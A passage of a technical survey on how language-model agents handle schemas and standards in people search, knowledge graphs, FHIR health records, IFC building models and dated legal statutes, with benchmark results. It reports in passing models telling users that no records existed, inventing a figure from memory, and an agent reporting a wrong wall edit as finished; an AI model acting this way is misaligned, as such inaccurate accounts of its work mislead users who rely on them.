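The researchers also recorded what the models told the user after a search came back empty. In 94 such runs, the model tried another value 11 times, and none worked. One model looking for information-security staff made two sensible guesses, "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the accepted value was `it`. In 41% of the runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, though sometimes with a caveat. In 12% it invented a figure. In one run, it answered from memory that US companies had 5 to 7 million engineers.

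These agents did much worse than agents that worked out the structure of a private knowledge graph without an ontology, probably because the people-search service offers no way to list its departments. When a search returns nothing, Li and colleagues suggest repeating it without the filter. This would show whether the service has any records to filter, but not whether it recognized the term, because a company may really have no vice presidents.

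Granularity causes a different failure. A car-listing service accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars, but described its condition field only as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible cars. Checking the request against the schema can't reveal this error, because `used` is a permitted value.

One result shows that a standard vocabulary can prevent a mismatch even when nobody supplies it to the agent. Another service had a language field with no documented values, and the service returned nothing for full names such as "English". Every model used `en`, `es` and `fr` unprompted, because these codes come from an international standard that is common in the models' training data. This probably works best for short, well-known lists. GPT-4's poor recall of ICD-10-CM suggests that it doesn't extend to a catalogue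 with tens of thousands of codes.

### Ontology terms with no data behind them

An ontology can itself cause a silent failure if it defines more than the data contains. This is a particular risk in a virtual knowledge graph, which leaves the data in its original tables. *Mapping Patterns for Virtual Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes such a graph as having three parts, which are the data sources, an ontology, and mappings that link the two. The 2023 insurance experiment used this kind of arrangement.

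Suppose the insurer's ontology has a relation `reinsuredBy`, for policies whose risk the insurer has passed on to another company. The reinsurance records are in a spreadsheet that nobody has mapped. A manager asks which policies have reinsurance, and the agent writes:

```
SELECT ?policy WHERE {
  ?policy :reinsuredBy ?company .
}
```

The query is valid and uses the right relation, so it passes an ontology check. The translation software finds no table for `reinsuredBy` and returns an empty list, as it would if the insurer had no reinsurance. An agent that reads the full ontology is more likely to make this mistake than one that has not seen `reinsuredBy`.

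Xiao, Xue and colleagues designed NaVQA (IJCAI 2026) for this problem. As Orzechowski and colleagues describe it, NaVQA restricts the agent to the ontology terms that the data actually represents. In the example, the agent would no longer see `reinsuredBy`. This removes one cause of false empty results, but the agent still has to tell the manager that it has no reinsurance data. It might instead choose the nearest remaining term, as the models did with the used cars. It might therefore be safer to keep the term visible and mark it as unavailable.

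The restriction also means that the ontology an agent can safely use depends on the mappings. An industry body can define terms such as reinsurance for every insurer, but each company has to work out which terms its own data supports, and that list changes whenever someone maps another table. The ontology and the data may not match even when they have the same publisher, as the mismatches between UniProt's ontology and its data showed.

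Another approach is to let the agent explore the graph before it writes a query. *KGVoyager* (2026) describes an agent with tools for finding the classes and entities in an unfamiliar graph. The tools rely on the graph recording types in a standard way and supplying an index of all its entities. Such an agent could discover that a relation has no data, but only if it checked.

Even a mapped term can return nothing when a particular fact is missing. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examines a small sample of failed queries on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. When asked who published *Writers & Lovers*, the model identified the right book, but Wikidata had no publisher recorded for it. Gaps like this accounted for half of the errors the researchers verified. Restricting the agent to terms with data wouldn't prevent this failure, because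 Wikidata records publishers for other books.

### Health records in a standard format

Many health systems now exchange records in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into "resources", each with a defined set of fields. Part of a laboratory result might look like this:

```
{ "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "text": "Potassium" },
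  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-02",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 4.1, "unit": "mmol/L" } }
```

FHIR removes some kinds of mismatch. An agent can expect to find laboratory results in Observation resources at any hospital that uses it. These resources also have a place for the unit next to the number, which could have helped the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on questions from clinicians, with answers drawn from real, de-identified hospital records. It includes four difficulties that the FHIR format doesn't remove: reasoning about time, searching thousands of records, matching case-sensitive terms, and handling questions for which the patient has no matching data.

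All four can arise in one question. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's last potassium level before an operation. The agent has to search what may be thousands of resources for the potassium results, then use their dates to pick the right one. If it searches for "potassium" and the hospital writes "Potassium", a case-sensitive search returns nothing. The search would also return nothing if nobody had done the test, so the agent may wrongly report that nobody did.

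Only the case-sensitive term is a schema mismatch. FHIR standardises the field for a test's name, but a hospital can still fill it in its own way, just as design programs can export the same building differently in one standard format. A shared code from LOINC, the standard for laboratory tests, would solve the spelling problem wherever hospitals use it consistently. The code wouldn't help with the dates or the number of records, which depend on the agent's reasoning and its search tools. The doctor can trust an empty result only if the agent has searched under every name the hospital uses for the test and the records themselves are complete.

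### Matching one vocabulary to another

When two vocabularies differ, someone can write down which terms correspond. This takes time and knowledge of both the database and the field, so researchers have tried using language models to do it.

*Surprising Effectiveness of Self-Demonstrations in Enhancing Schema-Ontology Mapping with LLMs* (2026) reports an average F1 score of only 0.10 when a model had to match a database to an ontology and write the complete mapping in a single step. Splitting the work gave better results. Rules first narrow down the possible matches, then the model chooses among them using the ontology, the database structure and sample column values, which helps with cryptic column names. Carefully chosen worked examples in the prompt raised the scores considerably.

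*LLM4VKG* (Xiao et al., 2025) also uses language models to build virtual knowledge graphs. On RODI, a benchmark for linking databases to ontologies, its method improved on the best earlier F1 scores by 17% on average and by up to 39%. The method can also work with an incomplete ontology, which weakens the argument that the ontology must be finished first. Someone still has to decide what the missing parts should mean, however.

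A company that wants to use such a mapping needs to know how many of the matches are wrong, and an F1 score doesn't determine that. F1 combines precision (*p*), the share of proposed matches that are right, with recall (*r*), the share of true matches that the system finds:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

Suppose 100 database columns each have one true match. One system proposes five matches, all correct, and another proposes 100, of which ten are correct. Both have an F1 of about 0.10, but a reviewer would find no errors in the first list, while 90% of the second is wrong. The range of possible error rates narrows as F1 rises, but even at 0.87, the best score in the Brazilian coding test, anywhere from zero to 23% of the proposed matches could still be wrong. A buyer should therefore ask for the precision as well, preferably measured on the company's own data.

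Missing matches are easier to find than wrong ones. A missing match leaves a term like `reinsuredBy` without data, and software can list every such term. A wrong match returns real data with the wrong meaning. In the insurer's `policy` table, `agent_id` might record the agent who looks after the policy now. A model could easily match it to `soldByAgent`, since the name fits and every sample value is a real agent. Each query would then return a plausible name, which would be correct for policies that had never changed agents. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know how the company fills in that column, or ask someone in the IT department who does.

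## Building models: agents reading and editing IFC files

Construction has had a shared vocabulary since the 1990s, so matching vocabularies should be unnecessary there. In building information modelling (BIM), architects and engineers describe a building as a set of objects instead of a set of drawings. A door in a BIM model has a shape and a position, but also a type, a fire rating, and links to the wall around it and the floor it is on. Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), maintained by the international standards organisation buildingSMART, is the open standard for exchanging these models between programs from different vendors.

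An agent that reads an IFC file mostly works with three things:

- Typed elements: every object has a class, such as `IfcDoor`, `IfcWall` or `IfcSlab`.
- Relations: one relation places a door on a storey. Others record that the door fills an opening and that the opening cuts through a wall.
- Property sets: these are named groups of properties. `Pset_DoorCommon`, for example, holds a door's fire rating, acoustic rating and other common details.

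*BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) treats an IFC model as a graph, with elements as nodes and relations as edges. IFC therefore serves many of the functions of an ontology, although its main schema isn't written in OWL.

### One question, two files

Suppose a building manager asks an agent how many doors on the second floor are fire-rated. The agent could write this query in Python, using the open-source library IfcOpenShell:

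```
rated = [door for door in model.by_type("IfcDoor")
         if get_container(door).Name == "Level 2"
         and get_pset(door, "Pset_DoorCommon", "FireRating")]
print(len(rated))
```

It collects every door, keeps those on the storey named "Level 2", and counts the ones with a value for the standard fire-rating property. Here is one door from each of two invented files, in simplified notation:

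```
File A   IfcDoor "D-201"      storey "Level 2"
           Pset_DoorCommon      FireRating = "EI30"

File B   IfcDoor "Tuer 014"   storey "OK OG2"
           ArchiCADProperties   Feuerwiderstandsklasse = "T30"
```

The query works on file A but prints 0 on file B, because no storey there has the name "Level 2". Even if the agent corrects the storey name, the query still prints 0, because file B stores the rating in a different property set under a German name. A manager could easily conclude from the 0 that the floor has no fire-rated doors.

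The names in file B are realistic. Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, found both "OK OG2" and `ArchiCADProperties` in the models they tested. A multilingual edition of buildingSMART's *Pset_DoorCommon* uses "Feuerwiderstandsklasse" as the German label for the standard property.

The part of the query that searches for `IfcDoor` works on both files. Hellin and colleagues point out that finding all elements of a class works in any language. The standard therefore helps the agent even in file B, but only until the agent needs a property.

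File A has some ambiguity too. According to the English edition of buildingSMART's *Pset_DoorCommon*, `FireRating` is a text label that follows the national fire safety classification. The standard specifies where the rating goes but leaves its wording to each country. If a modeller types "none" for an ordinary door, the query above will count it as fire-rated. An agent could also confuse the rating with `FireExit`, a separate property for doors that serve as an exit in a fire.

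### Why valid files differ

Files can also follow different versions of IFC. Of the 21 building projects that Hellin and colleagues collected, nine use IFC2X3, eleven use IFC4 and one uses IFC4X3. In IFC4, `Pset_DoorCommon` gained a `Status` property, which records whether a door is new, existing or due for demolition. An agent that relies on this property to plan a renovation will not find it in an IFC2X3 file.

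Depending on the export settings, a file from the design program Revit may contain the standard `FireRating`, Revit's own version, or both. Autodesk's *ParameterTypeId.FireRating Property* lists Revit's version as "Fire Rating", with a space. buildingSMART also allows modellers to record the rating once on a door type instead of on each door. The function `get_pset` checks both places, but a query that an agent writes from scratch might not.

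Some elements lose their type altogether. If a program can't classify an object, it may export it as a generic "proxy" element. A door exported this way still looks like a door on screen, and the file is still valid, but a search for `IfcDoor` misses it.

Modellers also create their own properties. In *Door fire rating*, a forum thread about the design program Archicad, Titiriga asks how to change the program's list of ratings, and another user recommends defining a property instead. That may suit the office's door schedule, but an agent from outside the office won't have been given the property's name. Even door width appears as `Width`, `Rough Width`, `NominalWidth` or `Breite (B)` in the files that Hellin and colleagues examined, although IFC has had a standard attribute for it since its earliest versions. They argue that IFC permits this variety by design, because it has to accommodate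 every vendor's way of modelling.

### Inspecting the file before answering

Hellin and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested whether an agent can cope with this variety by looking at each file first, a method they call adaptive exploration. The agent receives a question and a file, writes and runs some Python, and reads the output. It uses what it finds to write more code, until it can answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. For the door question, it might list the storeys, print all the properties of one door, notice "Feuerwiderstandsklasse" and only then count.

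In the comparison version, the same model wrote one program without seeing the file's contents. The software ran it once, and the model then had to answer from the program's output or decline.

The researchers ran the test on ifc-bench v2, a question set they published with their study. It contains 1,027 questions about 37 building models from 21 projects. They used about half of the questions for development and the other 514 for the results. The table shows the percentage of questions that the language model GLM 4.7 answered correctly.

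| Type of question | Number | One program | Adaptive exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a property | 72 | 23.9% | 55.6% |
| Counting or adding up | 283 | 15.2% | 53.4% |
| Calculating from geometry | 57 | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| Information missing or unclear | 102 | 34.3% | 57.8% |
| All | 514 | 19.1% | 56.0% |

A language model graded the answers and accepted only those that were complete, relevant, based on acceptable evidence and open about their method. The one-program version declined to answer about half of the questions, while the adaptive agent declined fewer than 7%. A smaller model, GLM 4.5 Air, scored higher with adaptive exploration (25.7%) than GLM 4.7 did with a single program.

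Hellin and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The adaptive agent can discover how each file is organised, and it can recover when its code fails or returns something unexpected. The experiment can't separate the two because they didn't test a version that could repair its errors but not explore. The gap is also largest for geometry, where the difficulty is often a long calculation rather than an unfamiliar name. One question was about the volume of concrete in a building's walls, which the file didn't contain. The adaptive agent took 13 rounds to identify the concrete layers and work out their share of each wall. The 37-point gap is therefore good evidence for letting agents inspect files, but it doesn't measure how much non-standard names reduce accuracy.

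Looking up a property was harder for the adaptive agent than calculating from geometry. Many lookup questions ask for a full list, so one omission makes the answer wrong. About a quarter of the lookup questions concern materials, and the agent got only 42% of those right, because IFC stores materials in deeply nested structures and the agent often stopped searching too early.

The researchers also gave the agent hand-written functions for common tasks. These made no significant difference to GLM 4.7's score and reduced GLM 4.5 Air's from 25.7% to 15.4%, because the smaller model kept calling them without making progress. Documentation for the Python library raised the smaller model's score by 4.9 points and didn't help the larger one. In the protein study, ontologies in the prompt also helped mainly the weaker models.

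More uniform data might help more. Hellin and colleagues cite a system that answered 97% of questions about buildings described in Brick, a standard ontology for building equipment and sensors. They attribute this accuracy to Brick's known, consistent schema, whereas IFC files vary. The figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and models were different.

Hellin and colleagues tested adaptive exploration with two models from one company and ran each test once. They consider the result of 56% too low for unsupervised use where safety is at stake. Stronger models have since come out and may do better.

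However, an agent can't find a fact in the file if nobody entered it. For example, a client may decide in a meeting to upgrade every door on a floor without anyone updating the model. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) contains 143 tasks that require both the IFC file and facts mentioned in earlier chats. Two of its four authors work at Nemetschek, a construction-software group. Without access to the chats, the agent answered no question fully. It got 32.4% right with the best memory system, and 83.2% with all the user's earlier messages in its prompt. The agent had lacked a record of the decisions, which a better vocabulary wouldn't have supplied.

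### Editing a model

A wrong edit, unlike a wrong answer, changes the file that everyone else on the project uses. BIM-Edit tests agents on 324 edits to 11 realistic buildings and 36 small scenes. Each task is to create, change or delete a wall, slab, door, window, column or room. Some instructions give the element's ID, and others describe its position or connections. Nithyanantham and colleagues compare each result with a model edited by hand and give the result three scores.

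The geometry score measures whether the shape is right and in the right place. Software samples points on the surfaces of the agent's version and the correct version and finds the typical distance *d* between them. If *D* is the diagonal of a box around both versions, the score is

*S* = *e*^(−5*d*/*D*)

A perfect match scores 1, and an error equal to a tenth of the diagonal scores about 0.61. The semantics score measures the accuracy of each element's class and properties. The topology score measures whether the agent added, removed or changed the right elements and relations, with relations counting for 70%.

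| Model | Geometry | Semantics | Topology | Average | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 68.9% | 41.8% | 37.8% | 49.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 35.9% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 33.9% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.1% | 38.7% | 43.0% | 43.9% | 1.2% |

These were the four best of seven models. A task counts as fully solved only if all three scores are at least 98%, and the best model fully solved 11 of the 324. The agents often produced roughly the right shape but got something else wrong.

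The scores in the semantics column depend partly on where an agent places an element, as well as on the vocabulary it uses. Before comparing classes, the software pairs each edited element with the correct one by how much they overlap. If an agent correctly classes a door as `IfcDoor` but puts it in the wrong place, the overlap may be too small to form a pair, and the door scores zero for semantics as well.

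Some zeros may also be due to the marking. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to move a window one metre in the positive *y* direction. It changed the *y* coordinate by one metre and scored zero on everything, because the window was somewhere else in the hand-edited reference model. Nithyanantham and colleagues acknowledge that the new coordinates match the instruction. Perhaps the agent used the wall's own axes and the person who made the reference used the building's. With only one reference per task, a reasonable reading of the instruction can score zero.

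*BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller benchmark from largely the same team. Its 100 tasks include questions and edits, and each task's score is the share of its criteria that the agent meets. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 50.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 31.3%. Opus scored 81.1% when creating elements and 18.9% when deleting them, but in BIM-Edit creating elements was the hardest operation. One likely reason for the difference is that BIBIMBAP's creation tasks mostly involve simple elements with dimensions given in the prompt.

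### Errors of vocabulary, relations and space

An agent makes a vocabulary error when it uses the wrong name or class, for example if it searches for `FireRating` in file B or records a new door as a window or a proxy. Standard terms can prevent these errors if both the agent and the modellers use them. But vocabulary errors can't be the main problem in the editing tests. When BIM-Edit's instructions gave the element's ID and every dimension, the best model fully solved only 5.6% of the tasks. On similar tasks in BIBIMBAP, Opus met 65.8% of the criteria.

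Many failures involved relations that IFC already defines. Deleting a door can leave its opening in the wall. In a BIM-Edit task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lengthened a wall correctly but didn't update its connections to the neighbouring walls. It scored 100% for geometry and semantics but 47% for topology. Software could look for such leftovers, but deciding whether they are errors would require knowing the designer's intention. A wall may have an empty opening because someone deleted a door carelessly, or because the architect wanted an archway.

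A vocabulary is least able to fix spatial errors. GPT-5.4 Pro was asked to make a wall 24 cm thick "in -x-direction". It found the right wall from a description of its neighbours, but then changed the wall's *x* dimension from 4.45 m to 0.24 m. In the wall's own coordinates, *x* evidently ran along its length, so the agent had shortened the wall instead of changing its thickness. The topology score was 100%, and the agent reported that it had finished. Its edit used only valid terms but was still wrong, much like the well-formed but wrong queries that passed the ontology checks on the protein database.

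Other failures concern architectural judgment. A BIBIMBAP task asks which door people would perceive as the entrance. GPT-5.4 searched the doors for a keyword that would identify it, found none and chose the first door on the list, which happened to be right. A standard property for entrances would have made this easy only if someone had already judged which door was the entrance and recorded it.

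### A narrower agreement: the Information Delivery Specification

IFC offers a place for a fire rating but doesn't oblige anyone to fill it in. A client can require that with an Information Delivery Specification (IDS), a file that states what information a model must contain. buildingSMART approved version 1.0 of this standard in June 2024. Each rule in an IDS has one part that selects elements and another that lists their requirements. For the fire-rated doors, a rule could look like this in simplified notation:

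```
applies to   every IfcDoor
requires     Pset_DoorCommon.FireRating
             with one of: "none", "EI30", "EI60", "EI90"
```

Software that checks IFC files against the rule would reject file B, whose doors lack the property, before any agent had to answer questions about them. The rule also specifies the wording, so an agent that has read it knows to exclude doors marked "none". Because every door must have a value, a blank is now an error that someone has to correct, and agents don't have to interpret it.

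An IDS can require national or company-specific properties as well as standard ones, according to buildingSMART's description, quoted in OSArch's *IDS*. A German client could require "Feuerwiderstandsklasse" in every file, and an agent with the IDS would know where to look. For this question, the agent benefits from having one compulsory name that software has tested for, whether or not the whole industry uses that name.

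This narrower agreement probably helps an agent that looks up properties more than IFC alone does. It still depends on IFC, because the rule needs a class such as `IfcDoor` to select the doors. The client must also be able to insist on it, which is easier for a new building than for old files whose authors are no longer available.

Nobody has yet measured the effect. Hellin and colleagues suggest testing whether an IDS would narrow the gap between their two methods, but they had not checked any of their 37 models against one. They noticed that agents were more accurate on student models than on most others of similar size. The students had checked and corrected these models as part of their course, which fits the idea that consistent data helps, though coursework may also be simpler than commercial projects.

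An IDS wouldn't prevent most of the editing failures. van Berlo and Fischer (2023) explain in *IDS* that it covers a model's alphanumeric information, while a separate kind of specification, the model view definition, covers geometry and the class hierarchy. The shortened wall could keep all its required properties and pass. The rule above also wouldn't check a door exported as a proxy, because it selects only `IfcDoor`. If a modeller enters "EI30" for an ordinary door, the check accepts it because the value is on the list.

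Someone also has to write the IDS, which takes knowledge of IFC's classes and property sets. In *Ishigaki-IDS-Bench*, Kanazawa, Hidaka and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to turn 166 written requirements into IDS files. Most of the team works at ONESTRUCTION, a Japanese construction-technology company. The best pass rate on buildingSMART's audit tool, which checks that an IDS file is valid, was 33.1%. Typical mistakes involved property set names and value limits, which an agent needs from the finished file. Starting from a draft seemed to help, as GPT-5.5 passed 79.5% of the time when it revised an existing IDS but only 9.0% when it had a single request and no draft.

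The company has also trained a small model, using the audit tool to reward valid output. *Ishigaki-IDS* (Kanazawa, Ando and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65.1% of the model's files passed the audit. In a trial with six practitioners, using the model's drafts cut the total time needed to produce a correct IDS by 54.7%. The larger models in the comparison had only one attempt each and couldn't run the audit tool, so an agent that could use it to fix its mistakes might close some of the gap.

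An IDS can pass the audit without matching what the client wanted. The small model's valid files averaged about 0.43 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' version. If a draft requires acoustic ratings where the client asked for fire ratings, the audit tool will accept it, and every building model that follows it will pass a check for the wrong property. A person who knows the requirement therefore still has to read the IDS before it goes into a contract.

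## Statutes and amendments: legal ontologies for legal research systems

Lawyers often need the old wording of a statute, because courts usually judge an event by the law in force when it happened. In Germany, tenants can now object by email to the end of a lease on grounds of hardship, but until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter. A research system can therefore find the right section but give the wrong answer because it used the wrong version, a problem that also affects clinical codes.

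Some legal ontologies describe documents by recording which articles a law contains, when each wording applied and which amendment changed it. Others encode what the rules mean, so that software can work out what a person must or may do. Encoding meaning is much harder than describing documents, and a research system can benefit from document descriptions alone.

### Standards for legal documents

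Akoma Ntoso is an XML format for legislation, judgments and parliamentary records. The standards body OASIS (2018) published it as an official standard. It labels the parts of a text so that software can detect where an article begins and ends. The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives each law a permanent web address and standard metadata, such as its type and date. National publishers adopt ELI voluntarily (data.europa.eu, *European Legislation Identifier*).

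Both standards distinguish a law from its versions. UNSCEB's *AKN4UN Metadata*, a guide to using Akoma Ntoso for United Nations documents, gives the example of a treaty on the exploitation of space. The treaty approved in 2000 is a "work", and its Spanish text as amended in 2006 is an "expression" of that work.

Hudson de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, wants to track each provision separately. de Martim (2025), in *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms*, argues that neither standard does this fully. Akoma Ntoso can link an amendment to the provision it changes, but publishers typically store the law at each date as a separate document. ELI mainly describes relations between whole laws. Brazil's own standard, LexML, can at least name one provision on one date:

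```
urn:lex:br:federal:constituicao:1988-10-05;1988@2000-02-14!art6_cpt
```

The part before `@` identifies the 1988 constitution, the date after it identifies the version, and `art6_cpt` is the main text of Article 6. De Martim's model adds the relations between these versions and treats each amendment as an event that ends one version and creates the next.

### One article in four versions

Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution lists social rights. Congress has added to the list three times:

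| Published | Change to the list |
|---|---|
| 5 October 1988 | Original list, including education, health, work and leisure |
| 15 February 2000 | Adds housing |
| 4 February 2010 | Adds food |
| 16 September 2015 | Adds transport |

A lawyer might ask which rights the article listed on 1 June 2012. Two amendments had taken effect by then, so the answer includes housing and food but not transport. The article's wording on that date is in Câmara dos Deputados and Senado Federal's *Emenda Constitucional nº 64, de 4 de fevereiro de 2010* (2010).

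Many research systems search by textual similarity. They convert the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for finding Article 6 but not for choosing between its versions, because each differs from the next by a single right. The 2010 wording doesn't mention 2012, so similarity is a poor basis for choosing it. The system could easily return the 2015 wording and mislead the lawyer into thinking that transport was already on the list. If it stores only current law, it can't find the right version.

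With dated versions, the system can compare dates instead. de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, specifies a set of tools for this. In simplified notation, an agent would answer the lawyer's question in three steps:

```
resolveItemReference("Article 6, caput")        ->  the provision
getValidVersions(provision, at="2012-06-01")    ->  the 2010 version
getVersionTextUnits(version)                    ->  its wording
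```

The first step may use similarity and can pick the wrong provision. The second step uses a fixed rule to select the version that began on or before the date and had not yet ended.

A table with columns for the provision, start date, end date and wording would work as well as a graph for that rule. The graph is more useful for questions about the amendments themselves. In *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025), an "action" links the amending provision to the version it ended and the version it created. An agent can follow these links to learn why housing is on the list, or to find everything the 2000 amendment changed. A text search might miss some of those changes, because an amended provision needn't mention the amendment.

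Either method depends on correct dates. The housing amendment is dated 14 February 2000 but took effect on publication the next day. In de Martim's example, the identifier for the new version contains the 14th, while the description of the change gives the 15th as the start. Software that took the start date from the identifier would put the amendment in force a day early, which could matter in a dispute over that day.

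de Martim classes a dated version as an "expression" in the retrieval paper and as a separate "work" in the paper on modelling. As with insurers that treat renewals differently, the choice doesn't affect the lookup for June 2012, but it would matter to anyone merging two publishers' graphs.

### Dated retrieval in tests

de Martim's papers describe a design and illustrate it with examples, but don't measure its accuracy. de Martim acknowledges this and also warns that if an amendment is missing from the graph, every step can run correctly and still produce a misleading answer. *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) did measure the accuracy of a graph-based legal system, but on predicting court judgments, which doesn't test whether it can find past versions.

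The clearest test of dated retrieval used no ontology or graph. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven language models 209 questions about past values in the French tax code, such as thresholds and allowances. The researchers work at Talia, in Paris, and at Databricks, a data software company. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right article and the exact figure for the date.

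| What the models received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.0% |
| The current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| Results of a search that selected versions by date | 98.3% |
| The right version of the right article | 99.1% |

The two low scores are low largely because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current text contains the answer to only one of them. The 98.3% score is more informative. The search found five likely articles and took the version of each in force on the date in the question, using start and end dates from Légifrance, the French government's legal database.

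This is good evidence that dated versions matter and that a system can use them without an ontology in OWL. The system still relied on structured data that an official publisher maintains. The questions also made search easier, since each gave a date and 84% contained the article number.

Research systems will get such questions less often than the French test might suggest. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked the citations in part of an earlier set of Thai legal questions after two years and found that 2.3% no longer matched the current text. But 25% of the cited sections had changed at some point, so questions about older events would carry a greater risk.

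*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) sets a harder test with 312 questions about German statutes. Each question describes events, and the system must work out which provisions and versions apply. The tenant's email is one of these questions. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful, but an amendment that August gave the police this power for certain traffic offences.

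The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 did on the 113 questions that depended on an older version of a single provision. Each figure is the share of answers with a perfect score.

| Method | Right version | Right conclusion | Right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15% | 35% | 4% |
| Web search | 63% | 64% | 42% |
| Dated search by similarity | 73% | 79% | 53% |
| Dated search by table of contents | 68% | 81% | 49% |

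Both dated searches first removed every version that wasn't in force on the date of the events. One then compared texts by similarity, while the other had the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents. Prior and colleagues found little difference between the two methods across the study, and concluded that getting the right period matters more than how the system searches within it. Web search did significantly worse on questions about events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because current versions are easier to find online.

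A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The results are far below the French ones, even with the right period selected. Finding a figure in an article is easier than identifying the relevant provisions from a story and applying them. With every method, the right reasoning was less common than the right version, so better version data can't fix all the remaining errors.

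A legal research system also needs a source for the dated versions. Germany has no official machine-readable database of its past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. Language models can't yet reliably produce the missing versions by applying the amendments themselves. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models reproduced the amended text exactly in 50% of cases after one amendment, and in 21% after a chain of amendments.

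### Which date counts

A single pair of start and end dates doesn't always determine which version of a law applies. De Martim gives the example of a tax law that comes into force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. A search for the law in force in November would find the new version, although the old one still governs November's taxes. Conversely, a more lenient criminal law can apply to acts committed before it existed.

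Recording separate dates for when a law applies and when it is in force could help here. ELI's metadata can do this for a law, and de Martim's model does it for each provision. An ordinary database could also hold the extra dates, but with a shared definition an agent could tell what each date means. The French and German tests didn't measure how much this distinction would improve answers.

### Error rates of commercial research tools

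Legal research tools have other problems besides version errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, tested three commercial products that search legal databases before answering. It counted answers as accurate if they were correct and their sources supported them.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% |
| Westlaw | 41% | 25% |
| Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% |

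The remaining answers, including a third of Westlaw's, contained a hallucination. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, so they had more chances to include a false statement. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular time or jurisdiction, but were also frequent on general questions, such as those from bar exams, so dated statutes would not have prevented most of them.

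These figures are more than two years old, and later results for other products are better. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT, with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Alexi's accuracy was 80% and the lawyers' was 71%, according to a press release promoting Alexi on Business Wire. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other. ChatGPT therefore came close to the products designed for legal research, which is some evidence that general systems can also do this work.

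The test can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market performs. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products included in the results struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or called for specific citations.

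### Translating statutes into rules

To encode what a statute means, someone has to turn its sentences into rules that software can apply. The German law on blood samples would look roughly like this:

```
r1   blood sample                         =>  a judge must order it
r2   blood sample, and delay would
     endanger the investigation           =>  police may order it
r3   blood sample, and certain traffic
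     offences (from 24 August 2017)       =>  police may order it

     r2 and r3 override r1
```

Logicians call such rules defeasible, because a conclusion holds unless an overriding rule applies. When the officer stopped the driver in March 2017, a judge was available and r3 didn't exist yet, so r1 applied and the order was unlawful. LegalRuleML, a standard format for such rules, can record when a rule is in force, when it takes effect and which period it applies to.

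Writing these rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) has models identify the basic facts in a passage of law and write rules that connect them. It then evaluates whether the rules are complete, have correct syntax and meaning, distinguish obligations from permissions, include the right conditions, and use sensible names consistently. Consistent names matter because software would treat `drunk_driving` and `driving_drunk` as unrelated facts. The models sometimes gave different output for the same input even with fixed settings, so checking one translation doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

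Confusing permissions with obligations is common. *PolicyKG* (2026) had a small model, Mistral 7B, sort 443 rules from institutional policies by type. It got 86.9% right but classed 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. In the blood sample law, that mistake would require the police to order a sample when the law only allows it. One cause is the word "may", which gives permission in "students may appeal" but expresses a possibility in "fees may change". Larger models would probably do better, but sorting rules by type is only one part of translating them.

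Human review can miss errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model from January 2024 translated four statements into code, and a person corrected the output until it seemed right. Three of the accepted translations were wrong, and the researchers noticed only while preparing the paper. One was supposed to measure the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, but it used a function that ignores altitude and so gives a distance of zero between a point 400 km up and the ground directly below.

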